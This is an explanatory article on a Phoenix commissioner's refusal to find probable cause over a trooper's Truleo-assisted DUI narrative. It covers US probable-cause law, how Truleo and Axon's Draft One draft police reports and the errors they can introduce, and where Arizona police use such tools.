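# The Arizona court that released a drunk-driving suspect over an AI-assisted arrest report

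## The arrest, the report and the release

In the autumn of 2026, Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Phoenix, Arizona, released Anthony Quidera, whom a state trooper had arrested for drunk driving. The trooper's report ended with a notice that an AI tool had helped produce it. Fenzel could not tell how much of the report the tool had written, so he declined to find probable cause, meaning facts that give reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed an offense. Quidera later faced charges over the same stop.

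The tool, made by a company called Truleo, is a form of generative AI, which is software that has learned the patterns of language from large quantities of text and can compose new text. American police departments have a clear reason to buy it. Many officers spend hours of each day writing reports, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, and a national shortage of qualified officers has left many departments with posts they cannot fill. Truleo and its competitor Axon claim that their products shorten the work. But the prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges who later read a report were not at the scene, and they rely on it as the officer's own account. Fenzel was one of these readers, and he objected to the report he was given.

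### The stop on Interstate 10

The fullest account of the case comes from the Phoenix television station ABC15, which worked from court records. On 29 October 2026, a trooper from the Arizona Department of Public Safety (DPS), the state police force that patrols Arizona's highways, saw a Dodge Charger heading east on Interstate 10 near 79th Avenue. This was at about 12:33 a.m., according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). No outlet has published the trooper's name. The trooper wrote that the car was doing over 100 mph in a 65 mph zone, failed to keep to its lane and ran along the left median shoulder.

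The trooper pulled the car over. He reported that Quidera, 37, had alcohol on his breath and bloodshot, red and watery eyes, and gave him a Horizontal Gaze Nystagmus test. In this test, the officer moves a pen or finger from side to side in front of the driver's face and watches whether the eyes jerk as they follow it, which alcohol can cause. The officer looks for three signs of this in each eye, for a possible total of six, and the trooper recorded all six. (ABC News attributed the six cues to "field sobriety tests" in general, which could suggest that Quidera failed six different exercises.) Quidera declined a preliminary breath test, which is done at the roadside with a handheld device. During a routine inventory of the car's contents, the trooper found several open containers on the passenger-side floor.

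The trooper arrested him for driving under the influence, exceeding the speed limit by more than 20 mph, and having an open container of alcohol in a vehicle.

Driving under the influence, or DUI, is the usual American name for driving while impaired by alcohol or drugs. One common form of the charge in Arizona is based on the driver's blood alcohol level. *Yavapai County judge accused of extreme DUI takes plea deal* (Arizona's Family, 2023) reports that the judge at an unrelated plea hearing read out the basic offense as operating or being in control of a vehicle with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more within two hours of driving. That is a class 1 misdemeanor, the most serious grade of lesser crime. Arizona also allows a DUI charge without a specific blood alcohol level, based on evidence that alcohol impaired the driver.

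None of the coverage mentions a blood alcohol reading for Quidera. As far as the public can tell, the claim that he was drunk rested at that stage on what the trooper smelled, saw and found, and on the report describing it. No court has tried these allegations.

### The trooper's statement

News stories have called the document that Fenzel read an arrest report, a police report and a probable cause statement, but these terms are not interchangeable. A police report is the department's own record of an incident. The officer writes it for supervisors, detectives and prosecutors, and it may grow over days as evidence comes in. A probable cause statement has a narrower purpose. The officer writes it to describe the arrest to the judge or commissioner who will see the suspect within a day. In Arizona, it is one section of a standard court form, Form IV. Either document can contain a narrative,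 which is a prose account of what happened.

ABC15 reported that the AI notice appears at the end of the narrative in the probable cause statement. The notice, in capital letters, refers to the document as a "report". No outlet has established whether the trooper used Truleo to write the statement or drafted a police report with it and then copied the narrative onto the court form.

The notice had three sentences. The first was "This report was generated with assistance from Truleo AI." According to the other two, the content reflected the officer's own observations and recollections, and every fact and statement came solely from the officer's account.

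DPS declined to discuss the case but described its rules to ABC News. Raul Garcia, speaking for the department, said that troopers may use AI only to help prepare a narrative, and that the trooper remains the author and is responsible for the report's accuracy. Before submitting a report, the trooper must check the draft against other evidence, including body-camera footage, and verify times, names, locations and actions. A supervisor must then review the report before it enters the official record. Anyone who uses the tool must first complete department-approved training.

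Garcia's published remarks were about reports and don't make clear whether a supervisor reads a probable cause statement before it goes to court. That statement has to reach the court within hours of an arrest, sometimes in the middle of the night. No one has reported whether the trooper in this case followed the rules.

### The hearing and its date

In Arizona, a person who stays in custody after an arrest must come before a judge or commissioner within 24 hours for a hearing called the initial appearance. The hearing is usually short. *Initial Appearances and Arraignments* (Adornetto, 2023), a set of training slides for Maricopa County's justice courts, lists the court's tasks: it determines probable cause, confirms the person's true name and address, explains the charges and the person's rights, decides on the conditions of release and sets the next court date.

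Fenzel presided over Quidera's first appearance. He is a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, the main trial court for the county that includes Phoenix. Commissioners are judicial officers who handle matters such as first appearances. Many news reports incorrectly call Fenzel a judge. Because he did not know how much of the narrative generative AI had written, he concluded that the court was "unable to determine probable cause at this time" and ordered Quidera's release.

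No outlet has given the date of that order. ABC News reported that Fenzel made it at the initial hearing. If so, the 24-hour limit means the hearing should have taken place on 29 October or very early on 30 October, since the stop was at about 12:30 a.m. on 29 October. ABC15 first reported the case two weeks later, on 12 November, and national outlets followed from 13 November.

A later ABC15 article suggests a different date for the order. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, published on 25 November, says that Fenzel had released the DUI suspect "earlier this month", which would put the order in November. The reporter was most likely dating the release loosely, counting from the station's own first story.

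The same article contains a small clue for the earlier date. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office (the MCAO of the title) is the county's main prosecuting agency. On 10 November, two days before the story broke, its law enforcement liaison, Tom Van Dorn, emailed police agencies about generative AI in their reports. He said the office had no definitive answer on what judges were looking for in AI disclaimers, and offered some sample wording. So prosecutors already believed that judges were reading the disclaimers closely. ABC15 did not connect the email to Quidera, and it could have had another cause, but one would expect such an email if Fenzel had ruled at the end of October.

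### What happened to Quidera's case

After the release, the case moved to Maricopa County's justice courts, which are lower courts that hear misdemeanors and traffic matters. Their records show that Quidera "was eventually charged", in ABC15's words, and that an arraignment was set for 12 November. An arraignment is the hearing where a defendant answers the charges, normally by pleading guilty or not guilty. No outlet has reported which office filed the charges or when.

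Quidera did not attend the arraignment, according to several outlets. The Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI to write* attributed this to Arizona's Family, a Phoenix television newsroom, and said he still faced allegations of DUI, speeding and possession of an open container. A court can issue an arrest warrant when a defendant misses an arraignment, but it is unknown whether this one did. No outlet had reported any further step in the case by early December.

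Arizona was already debating the use of AI in its courtrooms when the story appeared. On 30 September the Arizona Court of Appeals had ordered a new sentencing for Gabriel Horcasitas, whom a jury had convicted of manslaughter after a road-rage shooting. At the first sentencing the victim's sister had played an AI-generated video of the dead man addressing the court, and the appeals court held that the judge's reliance on it had made the procedure fundamentally unfair. The Arizona Supreme Court has declined to ban judges from using AI and has asked a committee to recommend clear standards, with a status report due by 1 March 2027. That request covers judges' use of AI but not police officers' use of it to draft reports.

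### Two errors in the coverage

Fenzel released Quidera from custody, though some outlets reported that he threw the case out. *Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report* (2026), from the small local site Focal News, says he "dismissed charges". It also says that Quidera missed his arraignment and still faces all three charges, which would be very unlikely after a dismissal. According to ABC15, the justice court charges came after the release, so that court did not yet have a case for Fenzel to dismiss. He also limited his finding to the information he had "at this time", and ABC News reported that he said the DUI case could still go forward.

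Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, an article for the American Bar Association's magazine, described the missed hearing on 12 November as Quidera's "trial date". It was the arraignment, which comes long before any trial. Focal News also reported that the trooper clocked the car at 30 mph over the limit, but by the trooper's own figures it was more than 35 mph over.

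Fenzel said he lacked information about how much the AI had contributed. The other common misreading, and the more consequential one, is that he treated the use of AI as disqualifying in itself. His next known order on the subject is evidence against that reading. On 12 November, police in Gilbert, a suburb of Phoenix, arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance. The officer's narrative ended with an acknowledgment that the officer had generated it using Draft One, Axon's tool for drafting police narratives from body-camera audio, and had then reviewed it in detail. Fenzel also handled this case, and with the AI-drafted narrative before him, he found probable cause on both misdemeanor charges, disorderly conduct and criminal damage.

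In the Gilbert order, Fenzel did reject the third charge, a felony count of aggravated assault, because the narrative did not show that the alleged victim had reasonably feared imminent injury. According to the narrative, the woman had made no specific threats and had not moved toward the alleged victim. ABC15 introduced its recap of the DUI case by saying that this was not the first time the commissioner had found no probable cause, which could easily lead a reader to think, wrongly, that AI was the reason in both cases.

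In the Gilbert case, Fenzel considered the evidence but wrote that its weight was "limited" because he had little information about how far the officer had relied on the AI tool. The cases differ in that the Gilbert officer had expressly vouched for having reviewed the text, while the notice in Quidera's case included no such assurance. But Fenzel found probable cause on at least one of the Gilbert charges, which he could not have done if he held that AI use alone made a narrative unusable. It is unclear how far other judicial officers share even the milder concern he expressed in Gilbert. Gilbert police told ABC15 that they knew of no other commissioner in the county's superior court who was making such findings.

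## Probable cause at a first court appearance

Fenzel had to decide whether the trooper's paperwork showed probable cause before he could keep Quidera in custody. The standard comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts treat an arrest as a seizure, so police need probable cause to make one.

### How much evidence probable cause takes

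An officer needs more than a sincere hunch to have probable cause for an arrest. Under the usual definition, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the facts and circumstances must be enough to lead a prudent person to believe that the suspect had committed, or was committing, an offense.

American law uses several standards of proof, and a drunk-driving case can involve most of them. The lowest is reasonable suspicion, which lets an officer stop someone briefly to investigate if specific facts justify it, such as a car drifting between lanes late at night. An arrest requires probable cause, which is a higher standard. The usual standard in civil lawsuits is a preponderance of the evidence, which means a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. To convict a driver of a crime, prosecutors must meet the highest standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

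Probable cause is a lower standard than the balance of probabilities. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court majority wrote that finely tuned trial standards have no place in this kind of decision. It declined to put a number on probable cause, referring instead to a "fair probability" and a "substantial chance" of criminal activity. A judge can therefore find probable cause while thinking that the suspect may well be innocent.

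*Gates* is also the leading case on how to weigh the evidence. In May 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing Lance and Sue Gates of selling drugs. According to the letter, Sue would drive the couple's car to Florida, and Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back with drugs in the trunk. Police confirmed that Lance flew to Florida, spent one night in a motel and headed north by car the next morning. A judge then issued a search warrant, and officers found marijuana. The Illinois courts threw out the evidence because the letter failed a two-part test that required police to show both that an informant was trustworthy and how the informant knew. The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned that test and told judges to weigh all the circumstances together, so that strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. The letter had wrongly predicted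 that Sue would fly home, when she went by car, but the majority did not think probable cause required perfection.

The standard still requires some facts behind an officer's conclusion. The majority gave the example of an officer who swears only that he "has cause to suspect and does believe" that illegal liquor is in a building. A judge who accepted that statement would be approving the officer's opinion without any facts to test it against.

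Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought the new approach gave too little protection. He wanted judges to insist on some assurance that the information came from an honest or credible person who had obtained it reliably. The majority replied that judges remained "perfectly free to exact such assurances as they deem necessary." This reply helps Fenzel, who wanted to know more about where a narrative had come from. But the justices were arguing about informants' tips, whereas the trooper in Quidera's case was describing a stop made in person. The majority also gave extra weight to detailed, first-hand accounts.

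### Why a judge must check the arrest

When police arrest someone without a warrant, no judge has reviewed the evidence beforehand. In *Gerstein*, the Supreme Court decided what must happen next. The case began in March 1971, when police in Dade County, Florida, arrested two men named Pugh and Henderson. Prosecutors charged them by "information," a document that a prosecutor can file without a grand jury. Pugh could not get bail because one of his charges carried a possible life sentence, and Henderson could not post a $4,500 bond. Florida gave people in their position no prompt way to have a judge review the evidence, and some could wait a month or more.

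The U.S. Supreme Court held this unconstitutional. At the scene of an arrest, a suspect might escape or commit another crime while the police look for a judge, so the officer's assessment is enough to justify the arrest and a short detention. Once the suspect is in jail, that danger has passed, but the harm from a mistaken arrest grows because the suspect may lose a job, income or family ties. The Court also refused to let a prosecutor's judgment replace a judge's, since the check has to come from someone independent of both the police and the prosecution.

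*Gerstein* required this check "promptly" after arrest but set no deadline, and lower courts disagreed about what the word meant. The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991). Riverside County, California, combined the probable cause check with arraignments and allowed itself two days, not counting weekends and holidays. Someone arrested late in the week could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. The justices voted five to four for a general limit of 48 hours, including weekends. After that, the government has to prove that an emergency or other extraordinary circumstance caused the delay. Even a shorter delay can be unlawful, for example if the police use the time to gather more evidence to justify the arrest. Justice Antonin Scalia, one of the dissenters, argued for an outer limit of 24 hours.

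### From the jail to the commissioner's decision

Arizona's 24-hour limit is stricter than the national one. It comes from *Rule 4.1. Procedure upon Arrest*, part of the state's Rules of Criminal Procedure, and if the police miss it, the person must go free. The rules call the judicial officer at this stage a magistrate. The Maricopa County Sheriff's Office's *About the Initial Appearance Hearing* lists a court session every three hours, day and night, including on holidays. (The page still mentions pandemic protocols, so the timetable may have changed.)

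For the hearing, the arresting officer has to complete Form IV, which the Arizona Supreme Court issues as Form 4(a), "Release Questionnaire." Much of it concerns the risks of releasing the suspect, with questions about earlier arrests, missed court dates, employment, housing and weapons. In the 2016 version, the instructions for the probable cause statement tell the officer to summarize the facts that establish it and to explain the crime in detail. They also suggest helpful kinds of evidence, such as an admission by the suspect or an officer having witnessed the offense. At the end, the officer certifies that the information is "true to the best of my knowledge."

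Two completed copies of the Arizona Supreme Court's *Release Questionnaire*, both from May 2026, are examples of what a commissioner reads. An officer at the sheriff's office filled them in to accuse a local police officer of hitting two handcuffed people. The narratives are only a few paragraphs each, but a reader who doubted them would know what to check, because they cite the evidence behind the main allegations: body-camera and surveillance video, interviews, and statements from staff who saw one of the blows.

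Some narratives may reach the court on a separate sheet from Form IV. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *A Journalist's Guide to Covering a Criminal Case From Arrest to Sentencing* (2025) lists the probable cause statement and Form IV as different items in the hearing's paperwork. Prosecutors have not yet reviewed the charges by this hearing, according to the Maricopa County Sheriff's Office, so the commissioner may be the first person outside law enforcement to read the officer's account.

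The hearing is much less formal than a trial. In *Gerstein*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed judges to decide probable cause from written statements and hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. An officer's narrative is hearsay when the officer is not there to testify. The Constitution does not require the state to produce the officer or let the suspect cross-examine anyone, and officers usually face no questions at this stage. Lawyers may also be absent. In training slides, Adornetto tells justice court judges to check whether a prosecutor and a public defender will be present.

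The majority in *Gerstein* defended this informality by arguing that judges deciding probable cause seldom have to settle whose story is more believable, and that full hearings for everyone in jail would add to the delays in an overloaded system. Four justices agreed that a judge must check the arrest but objected to ruling out these safeguards in advance. Justice Potter Stewart complained that the majority was giving a jailed person less protection than the law gave someone in a dispute over a bank account or a refrigerator.

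States can provide more, and Arizona does so when it may hold someone without bail. *Rule 7.4. Procedure* gives both sides the right to call and cross-examine witnesses at a bail eligibility hearing. For ordinary release decisions, the same rule lets the court use evidence that would be inadmissible at trial.

Fenzel's power to release Quidera came from *Rule 4.2. Initial Appearance*. Under paragraph (a)(4), the magistrate must decide whether probable cause exists and release the person immediately if "no probable cause is found." That wording fits Fenzel's order, even though he concluded only that he could not tell whether the trooper had grounds for the arrest. A magistrate who cannot decide has not found probable cause, and the paragraph does not allow the suspect to be kept in jail while the court waits for better paperwork.

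Quidera might well have been released that day anyway. *Rule 7.2. Right to Release* creates a strong presumption in favor of release before trial and allows courts to deny bail only in felony cases. For a misdemeanor such as basic DUI, the court must release the defendant on "own recognizance," meaning a promise to return without any payment, unless the state proves that further conditions are reasonably necessary to make sure the defendant returns or to protect someone. If Fenzel had found probable cause, he could have set a bond or other restrictions, but he would have needed a reason. His order may therefore have affected the terms of Quidera's release more than whether he was released.

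Under *Rule 4.1. Procedure upon Arrest*, a person must be released if no one files a complaint, the document that formally accuses them of a crime, within 48 hours of the initial appearance. This deadline is separate from the 48-hour limit in *Riverside*, which runs from the arrest and applies to the judge's check on probable cause. Missing the complaint deadline also cancels any preliminary hearing date, but the deadline put little pressure on prosecutors once Quidera was already free.

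### What the release order left open

When a magistrate finds no probable cause at an initial appearance, the suspect's detention ends. The order is not an acquittal, because there has been no trial, so prosecutors can still continue the case or file charges later.

In *Gerstein*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the probable cause check required by the Fourth Amendment concerns only custody before trial. A suspect has no constitutional right to have a judge review the decision to prosecute, and an unlawful detention does not by itself undo a later conviction. The justices contrasted this check with Alabama's preliminary hearings, where the judge decided whether the evidence justified a charge, and a finding of no probable cause could mean the suspect was never tried.

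Arizona's rules similarly distinguish release from dismissal. Under *Rule 7.2. Right to Release*, if the superior court finds no probable cause at a bail eligibility hearing, it must release the defendant. It must also dismiss the complaint if the state does not ask for a preliminary hearing and no grand jury or earlier hearing has already found probable cause. Paragraph (a)(4) of Rule 4.2, which governed Fenzel's decision, provides only for release, so Quidera could still face charges in the justice court after the commissioner released him.

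### Would the alleged facts normally be enough?

To see whether a commissioner would normally have found probable cause if the trooper had typed the same narrative without software, one has to compare the alleged facts with what the state must prove.

The Arizona Legislature's *28-1381. Driving or actual physical control while under the influence* is the state's basic DUI law. No blood alcohol reading has been reported for Quidera, so the relevant version of the offense is the one based on impairment. It requires that a person drove or was in actual physical control of a vehicle in Arizona while under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and was "impaired to the slightest degree." This is a low bar even at trial, since the driver need not have been obviously drunk.

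This version of the offense also doesn't require a chemical test. In 1983 the Arizona Court of Appeals rejected an argument that the older DUI law was too vague to apply without one. According to that ruling, *State v. Parker*, as copied in Counsel Stack's online legal database, Arizona courts had used the "slightest degree" standard since 1929.

The driving element is simple because the trooper reported stopping Quidera's car on an interstate highway in Phoenix. The smell of alcohol on Quidera's breath is good evidence of drinking. The open containers and his red, watery eyes add to it, though the containers were on the passenger's side and tiredness can redden a driver's eyes at half past midnight.

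Impairment is harder to show, because a person can drink without being impaired, so the manner of driving matters. Many sober people speed, but a driver who is going over 100 mph, cannot stay in a lane and drives along the median shoulder gives an officer reason to suspect impairment.

The eye test adds to that suspicion. Officers check each eye for three signs of nystagmus, or jerking of the eye: it jerks instead of tracking smoothly, it keeps jerking distinctly when turned as far to the side as it will go, and it starts jerking before it has turned 45 degrees. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that standardized the test, trains officers to treat four or more signs across both eyes as evidence of impairment, and the trooper recorded all six.

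The test can give misleading results because some medical conditions and drugs other than alcohol also cause nystagmus, and because the result depends on the officer carrying out the test properly. Arizona's highest court nevertheless held in *State v. Superior Court* (1986) that officers can use the test to help establish probable cause for a DUI arrest, although it did not allow the test to replace a chemical measurement of blood alcohol.

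Quidera also declined the roadside breath test. A commissioner could reasonably give the refusal little weight, since people refuse such tests for many reasons, and the other facts do not depend on it.

Together, these allegations would normally be enough for probable cause, probably by a comfortable margin. They are specific and first-hand, they support one another, and they cover every element of the offense. A defense lawyer could challenge several of them at trial, especially without a blood test, but the state did not have to prove guilt at the initial appearance. The speeding charge was simpler, because the trooper reported the car going more than 35 mph over the limit.

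The published parts of Fenzel's order do not identify any missing fact. In his later decision in the Gilbert case, by contrast, he rejected the felony charge because the narrative did not support one element of the crime. His doubt in Quidera's case was about who had written the narrative, so it applied to all three charges, including speeding.

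## How Truleo and Draft One write a police report

Fenzel wanted to know how much of the trooper's narrative the AI had written. Even the officer who signs such a report may struggle to tell, because the text mixes the officer's words, other people's words, standard wording, and phrases from a language model, the part of the software that composes text.

Officers using these tools can type in the facts, answer spoken questions, or upload a body-camera recording, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The software transcribes any speech and passes the transcript to the language model, which writes a first draft. The officer edits and signs the draft, and in many departments a supervisor approves it before it is filed. Draft One and Truleo's tool both work roughly this way, but Draft One normally starts from a camera recording, while Truleo has mostly promoted its tool as a way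 to dictate reports.

### How Draft One produces a first draft

Axon, the largest American maker of body cameras, announced Draft One in April 2024. At the time, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to the technology news site 404 Media. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, does not name the current model.

When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically to Axon's evidence storage system, where software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft. The officer picks one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge, and whether there was an arrest. The officer also chooses a length, from about 200 words up to 800.

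The software then analyzes the transcript and suggests details the officer might want to add. Officers can type or speak these details as rough notes, which the software will "polish". If the department allows it, an officer can skip the recording and have Draft One write the narrative from notes alone. So a court can't tell from the product's name whether a narrative came from a recording, the officer's notes or both.

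Along with the transcript and notes, the model receives instructions from the vendor. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, a podcast episode from the research institute RTI International, data scientist Anthony Berghammer said these instructions could be as simple as telling the model it is a police expert. Vendors usually keep them secret. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, objected in the same episode that a large part of what produced the report is hidden from both the police agency and the officer.

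The model generates the draft one word or part of a word at a time, each time calculating what is likely to come next. This makes the text fluent, but it can also add plausible details that nobody supplied. Draft One writes in the first person by default, so the officer may never have written or said a sentence that begins "I observed".

### Words that no officer said

The recording is the first source of outside words in a draft, because a body camera picks up suspects, bystanders, police radios and televisions as well as the officer wearing it. Murphy and O'Brien (2024), in *Cops are using AI to write reports*, described a draft for an Oklahoma City sergeant that drew on radio chatter and included a fact he did not remember hearing. The fact may well have been correct, but it came from the draft rather than his own memory.

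Background noise can also end up in a draft. In Heber City, Utah, the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing during a recording, and Draft One wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. The officer caught the mistake before submitting the report, according to Sims in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer*. A mistake based on dialogue from a crime drama would have been harder to spot.

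Draft One can also combine several recordings, including other officers' footage, according to an Axon product card. A narrative under one officer's name may therefore include things that only a colleague heard. By default, officers can use only recordings assigned to them, but departments can change this.

Transcription is another source of error. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) warned that speech-to-text software has trouble with Black English and could make similar mistakes with accents. A language model may then compound the errors by building sentences around a misheard word. Axon advertises drafts from mixed English and Spanish audio on its product card, but its May 2026 guide says Draft One supports only English and advises officers to translate aloud at the scene.

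The model can add details that are missing from its input, even when the input is accurate. The Federation of American Scientists described an assault case from a Carnegie Mellon University research project. According to the input, the victim was not taken to a medical facility, and no reason was given. In the AI-drafted report, the victim had refused to go. This attributes a decision to the victim that nobody had reported, and a lawyer could use it to suggest that the injuries were minor.

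Axon tries to prevent such additions by instructing the model to put an "[insert]" marker wherever a detail seems necessary but is missing, such as a suspect's height or what a scene looked like, according to the company's explainer on the product. This only helps if the model detects that the information is missing. The officer may also just delete the marker, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has pointed out, in which case the detail is left out of the narrative.

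### Editing, signing and filing the report

Once the officer accepts a draft, it opens in an editing window where the officer can check the recording and its transcript. Axon tells officers to correct mistakes, add what they observed and fill in the gaps. Draft One will not accept a report that still contains an "[insert]" marker, and some departments also set it to add absurd errors for officers to find.

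Departments can require officers to change a minimum share of the words, from 10% to 40%. Officers in Warren, Michigan, need to write only 10% of a narrative, according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026). Axon counts deleting or moving words as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement without adding any. Another officer might keep very little of the first draft, but both reports would carry the same notice that the officer had used AI.

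Before submitting the report, the officer types a name under an attestation that the officer has reviewed the text and believes it to be accurate. Departments can write their own attestation or use Axon's. The acknowledgment in the Gilbert case, as ABC15 quoted it, matches Axon's default wording exactly. Axon wrote the sentence about reviewing the report "in detail," though the Gilbert officer adopted the statement and is responsible for it.

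If the department uses Axon's records system, the report then goes straight to a supervisor for review. Otherwise, the officer copies the narrative into the department's own system. An officer can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before having to sign anything.

### How Truleo's tool works

Truleo, based in South Carolina, was already selling software that reviews body-camera footage when it introduced its report-writing tool, Field Notes. The review software transcribes the footage and analyzes the language for signs of professional or problematic conduct. It is separate from the report-writing tool, but departments can buy both.

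Most public information about Field Notes comes from its maker, Truleo. According to the company's *First law enforcement agency in Texas to use AI-powered police officer assistant*, an officer phones a secure number from the field and leaves a spoken account while the details are fresh. The software transcribes the account and turns it into polished text, which the officer can check and edit on a laptop in the car. Truleo's *Recognizing Police Professionalism* (2024) adds that a transcript of the body-camera footage can supplement the officer's voice message. A later announcement about a Carnegie Mellon study says Truleo also accepts typed input.

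The software may prompt the officer for more information. Anthony Tassone, Truleo's chief executive, told the US Justice Department's Office of Community Oriented Policing Services that after a domestic call, Field Notes prompts officers to record the names, birth dates and injuries of any children. Such prompts could make a report more complete, but they also influence which facts it covers, even when the officer supplies every answer.

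Truleo's Texas announcement claims that "the report is generated by the officer's voice, not AI," but it also says that AI cleans up mistakes and suggests improvements based on camera footage. Dictation gives the officer more control over the facts than an automatic summary of a recording does, but editing the officer's words can still change their meaning. If a trooper dictated "I think he crossed the line, maybe twice," and the software shortened it to "he crossed the line twice," the report would still contain the trooper's facts but omit the trooper's doubt.

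Field Notes runs on Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives software companies access to language models from several AI developers. The use of Bedrock therefore doesn't show which model wrote a report.

The COPS Office says the two products work in much the same way, with an officer uploading video and the software drafting a report from the audio. Truleo, however, emphasizes dictation. Both descriptions could be right, since Truleo accepts both video and dictation, and departments may use it differently.

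### How the Arizona trooper may have used it

DPS began working with Truleo on reviewing body-camera footage. In October 2024, the company announced that the department would join Arizona State University in a field study of AI for analyzing that footage (Truleo, 2024). The announcement did not mention report writing, and no outlet has reported when troopers started using Truleo to draft reports.

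No one has reported what the trooper who arrested Quidera gave the software. The trooper could have dictated or typed an account, used the camera's audio, or combined these. DPS told Pereira and Watts that troopers must check drafts against camera footage (*AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*), but it did not say whether the software also uses the footage to create them.

The best clue is the AI notice's phrase "solely on the officer's account." It suggests dictation or typing, because a camera recording would also have included Quidera's voice. This evidence is weak because the notice may be standard text that appears on every report, however the trooper used the tool.

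Fenzel noticed the same phrase. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* quotes his order, in which he wrote that the officer's "original account" had not been included. If the trooper dictated that account, there may once have been a voice recording to compare with the finished narrative, but it is not known whether DPS kept one. Tassone has argued that prosecutors need the officer's voice alongside these reports.

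### What the audio leaves out

Draft One does not process video. Axon's guide warns officers that it cannot include information that nobody spoke aloud during the call, unless they add it themselves. A bruise, a smell or a person's position in a room will therefore be missing from the transcript if nobody mentions it. (Some competing products do analyze images. Sims reported that Heber City was also testing one of these, Code Four.)

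Officers can adapt by talking more. Wendy Venegas, an officer in East Palo Alto, California, told the public broadcaster KQED that she describes incidents aloud as they happen so that the details will appear in the draft. This works for many observations, but an officer may not want to voice a suspicion in front of a suspect, and may not have time to describe anything during a struggle.

Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, argued on RTI International's podcast that nonverbal behavior is often more valuable than what people say, especially when they are lying. An officer might notice that someone was sweating or looking around nervously. An officer who dictates an account afterwards can include these details, so the limits of audio matter much less for a tool that starts from that account. The narrative then depends on what the officer remembers and thinks to mention.

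The allegations against Quidera show how much the input matters. As an illustration, the table below sorts the trooper's statements by where each could have come from. It does not reconstruct how the trooper wrote the report.

| Statement in the narrative | How a trooper could have known it | What body-camera audio could supply |
|---|---|---|
| The car was going over 100 mph | A speed-measuring device, or following the car at the same speed | The figure, if the trooper said it aloud, perhaps when explaining the stop |
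| It left its lane and used the median shoulder | Watching the car | Only a spoken description |
| Quidera's breath smelled of alcohol | Smell | Only a spoken remark |
| His eyes were bloodshot, red and watery | Looking at him | Only a spoken remark |
| He showed six of six cues on the eye test | Watching his eyes during the test | The trooper's instructions, but the score only if someone said it |
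| He declined a preliminary breath test | Asking him | The request and any spoken refusal |
| There were open containers on the passenger floor | Looking inside the car | Only a spoken remark |

Only the refusal, among these statements, would likely appear in full in an ordinary recording of the stop. If the trooper had relied on the camera alone and said little, the software would have had almost no basis for the rest. Either the trooper would have had to add the missing facts or the software would have had to invent them.

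The eye test would be especially easy for a model to get wrong. A transcript might show a trooper telling a driver to follow a pen with his eyes, then arresting him soon afterwards. From that, a model could generate a typical failing result, even though the audio would not reveal how the driver's eyes had moved. There is no evidence that this happened to Quidera. If the trooper dictated the score, it came from the only person in a position to observe his eye movements.

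The wording of the narrative doesn't settle the matter either. Pereira and Watts quoted a phrase from the trooper's report, "the odor of an intoxicating beverage emitting from his breath." It sounds like the stock phrasing police officers used in DUI reports long before they had AI, and a language model trained on such reports could easily produce it too.

### Where Arizona police use these tools

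DPS is one of several Arizona agencies that have adopted or tested AI report writing. Sahuarita, a town south of Tucson, chose Truleo for its police department of 67 sworn officers. KGUN 9's *Sahuarita Police first in Pima County to use AI assistant tool* described plans to train officers in phases and use the tool for spoken field notes, automated report writing and review of all body-camera footage. Police in Apache Junction and Casa Grande have also taken part in trials of Truleo, according to *Automating Body-Worn Camera Footage Review through AI*, but those trials covered camera review, not report writing.

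Gilbert police have used Draft One since the fall of 2025. They told ABC15 that it draws on body-camera recordings and information from officers, and that a supervisor must approve each report for content and accuracy. Axon's default settings block Draft One for felonies and for any incident that led to an arrest, but departments can lift these restrictions or add others, including a block on impaired-driving cases. Gilbert appears to have loosened the defaults, since the November domestic disturbance case involved both a felony and an arrest.

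Police departments elsewhere differ on which incidents they use Draft One for. The COPS Office reported that Oklahoma City limited it to minor incidents without arrests after prosecutors advised caution. Boulder, Colorado, also began with minor incidents but later allowed it for everything, including a sexual assault case.

The Pima County Sheriff's Department, which covers the Tucson area, tested Draft One with 20 deputies. A captain told Fox News that the trial had succeeded and that the department planned to extend the tool to corrections officers. But according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*, the county turned down a proposed 10-year, $45 million AI contract with Axon after the deputies' union opposed it, partly out of concern about money for hiring and keeping officers. It is unclear whether deputies still use Draft One.

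Phoenix is running a pilot of Draft One from 1 October to 31 December 2026. It covers patrol officers in the Mountain View Precinct and investigators who handle family cases and assaults (ABC15, 2026). City Councilwoman Ann O'Brien, who pushed for the trial, hopes it will put more officers on the streets during a staffing shortage. Phoenix allows drafts only from transcribed audio recordings, so officers cannot use Draft One's option to start from notes alone. They must correct the draft, including an error inserted on purpose, and sign an attestation before the report enters the records system.

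For patrol officers, the department will track overtime, response times, calls answered, arrests, how often officers activate their cameras, and time spent writing reports. For investigators, it will track two kinds of overtime, case outcomes and writing time. These figures could show whether the tool makes the department more efficient. But the published list includes no direct check of the reports' accuracy, even though the department will use the results to decide whether to extend the pilot or introduce Draft One throughout the force.

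## The commissioner's reasoning and the objections to it

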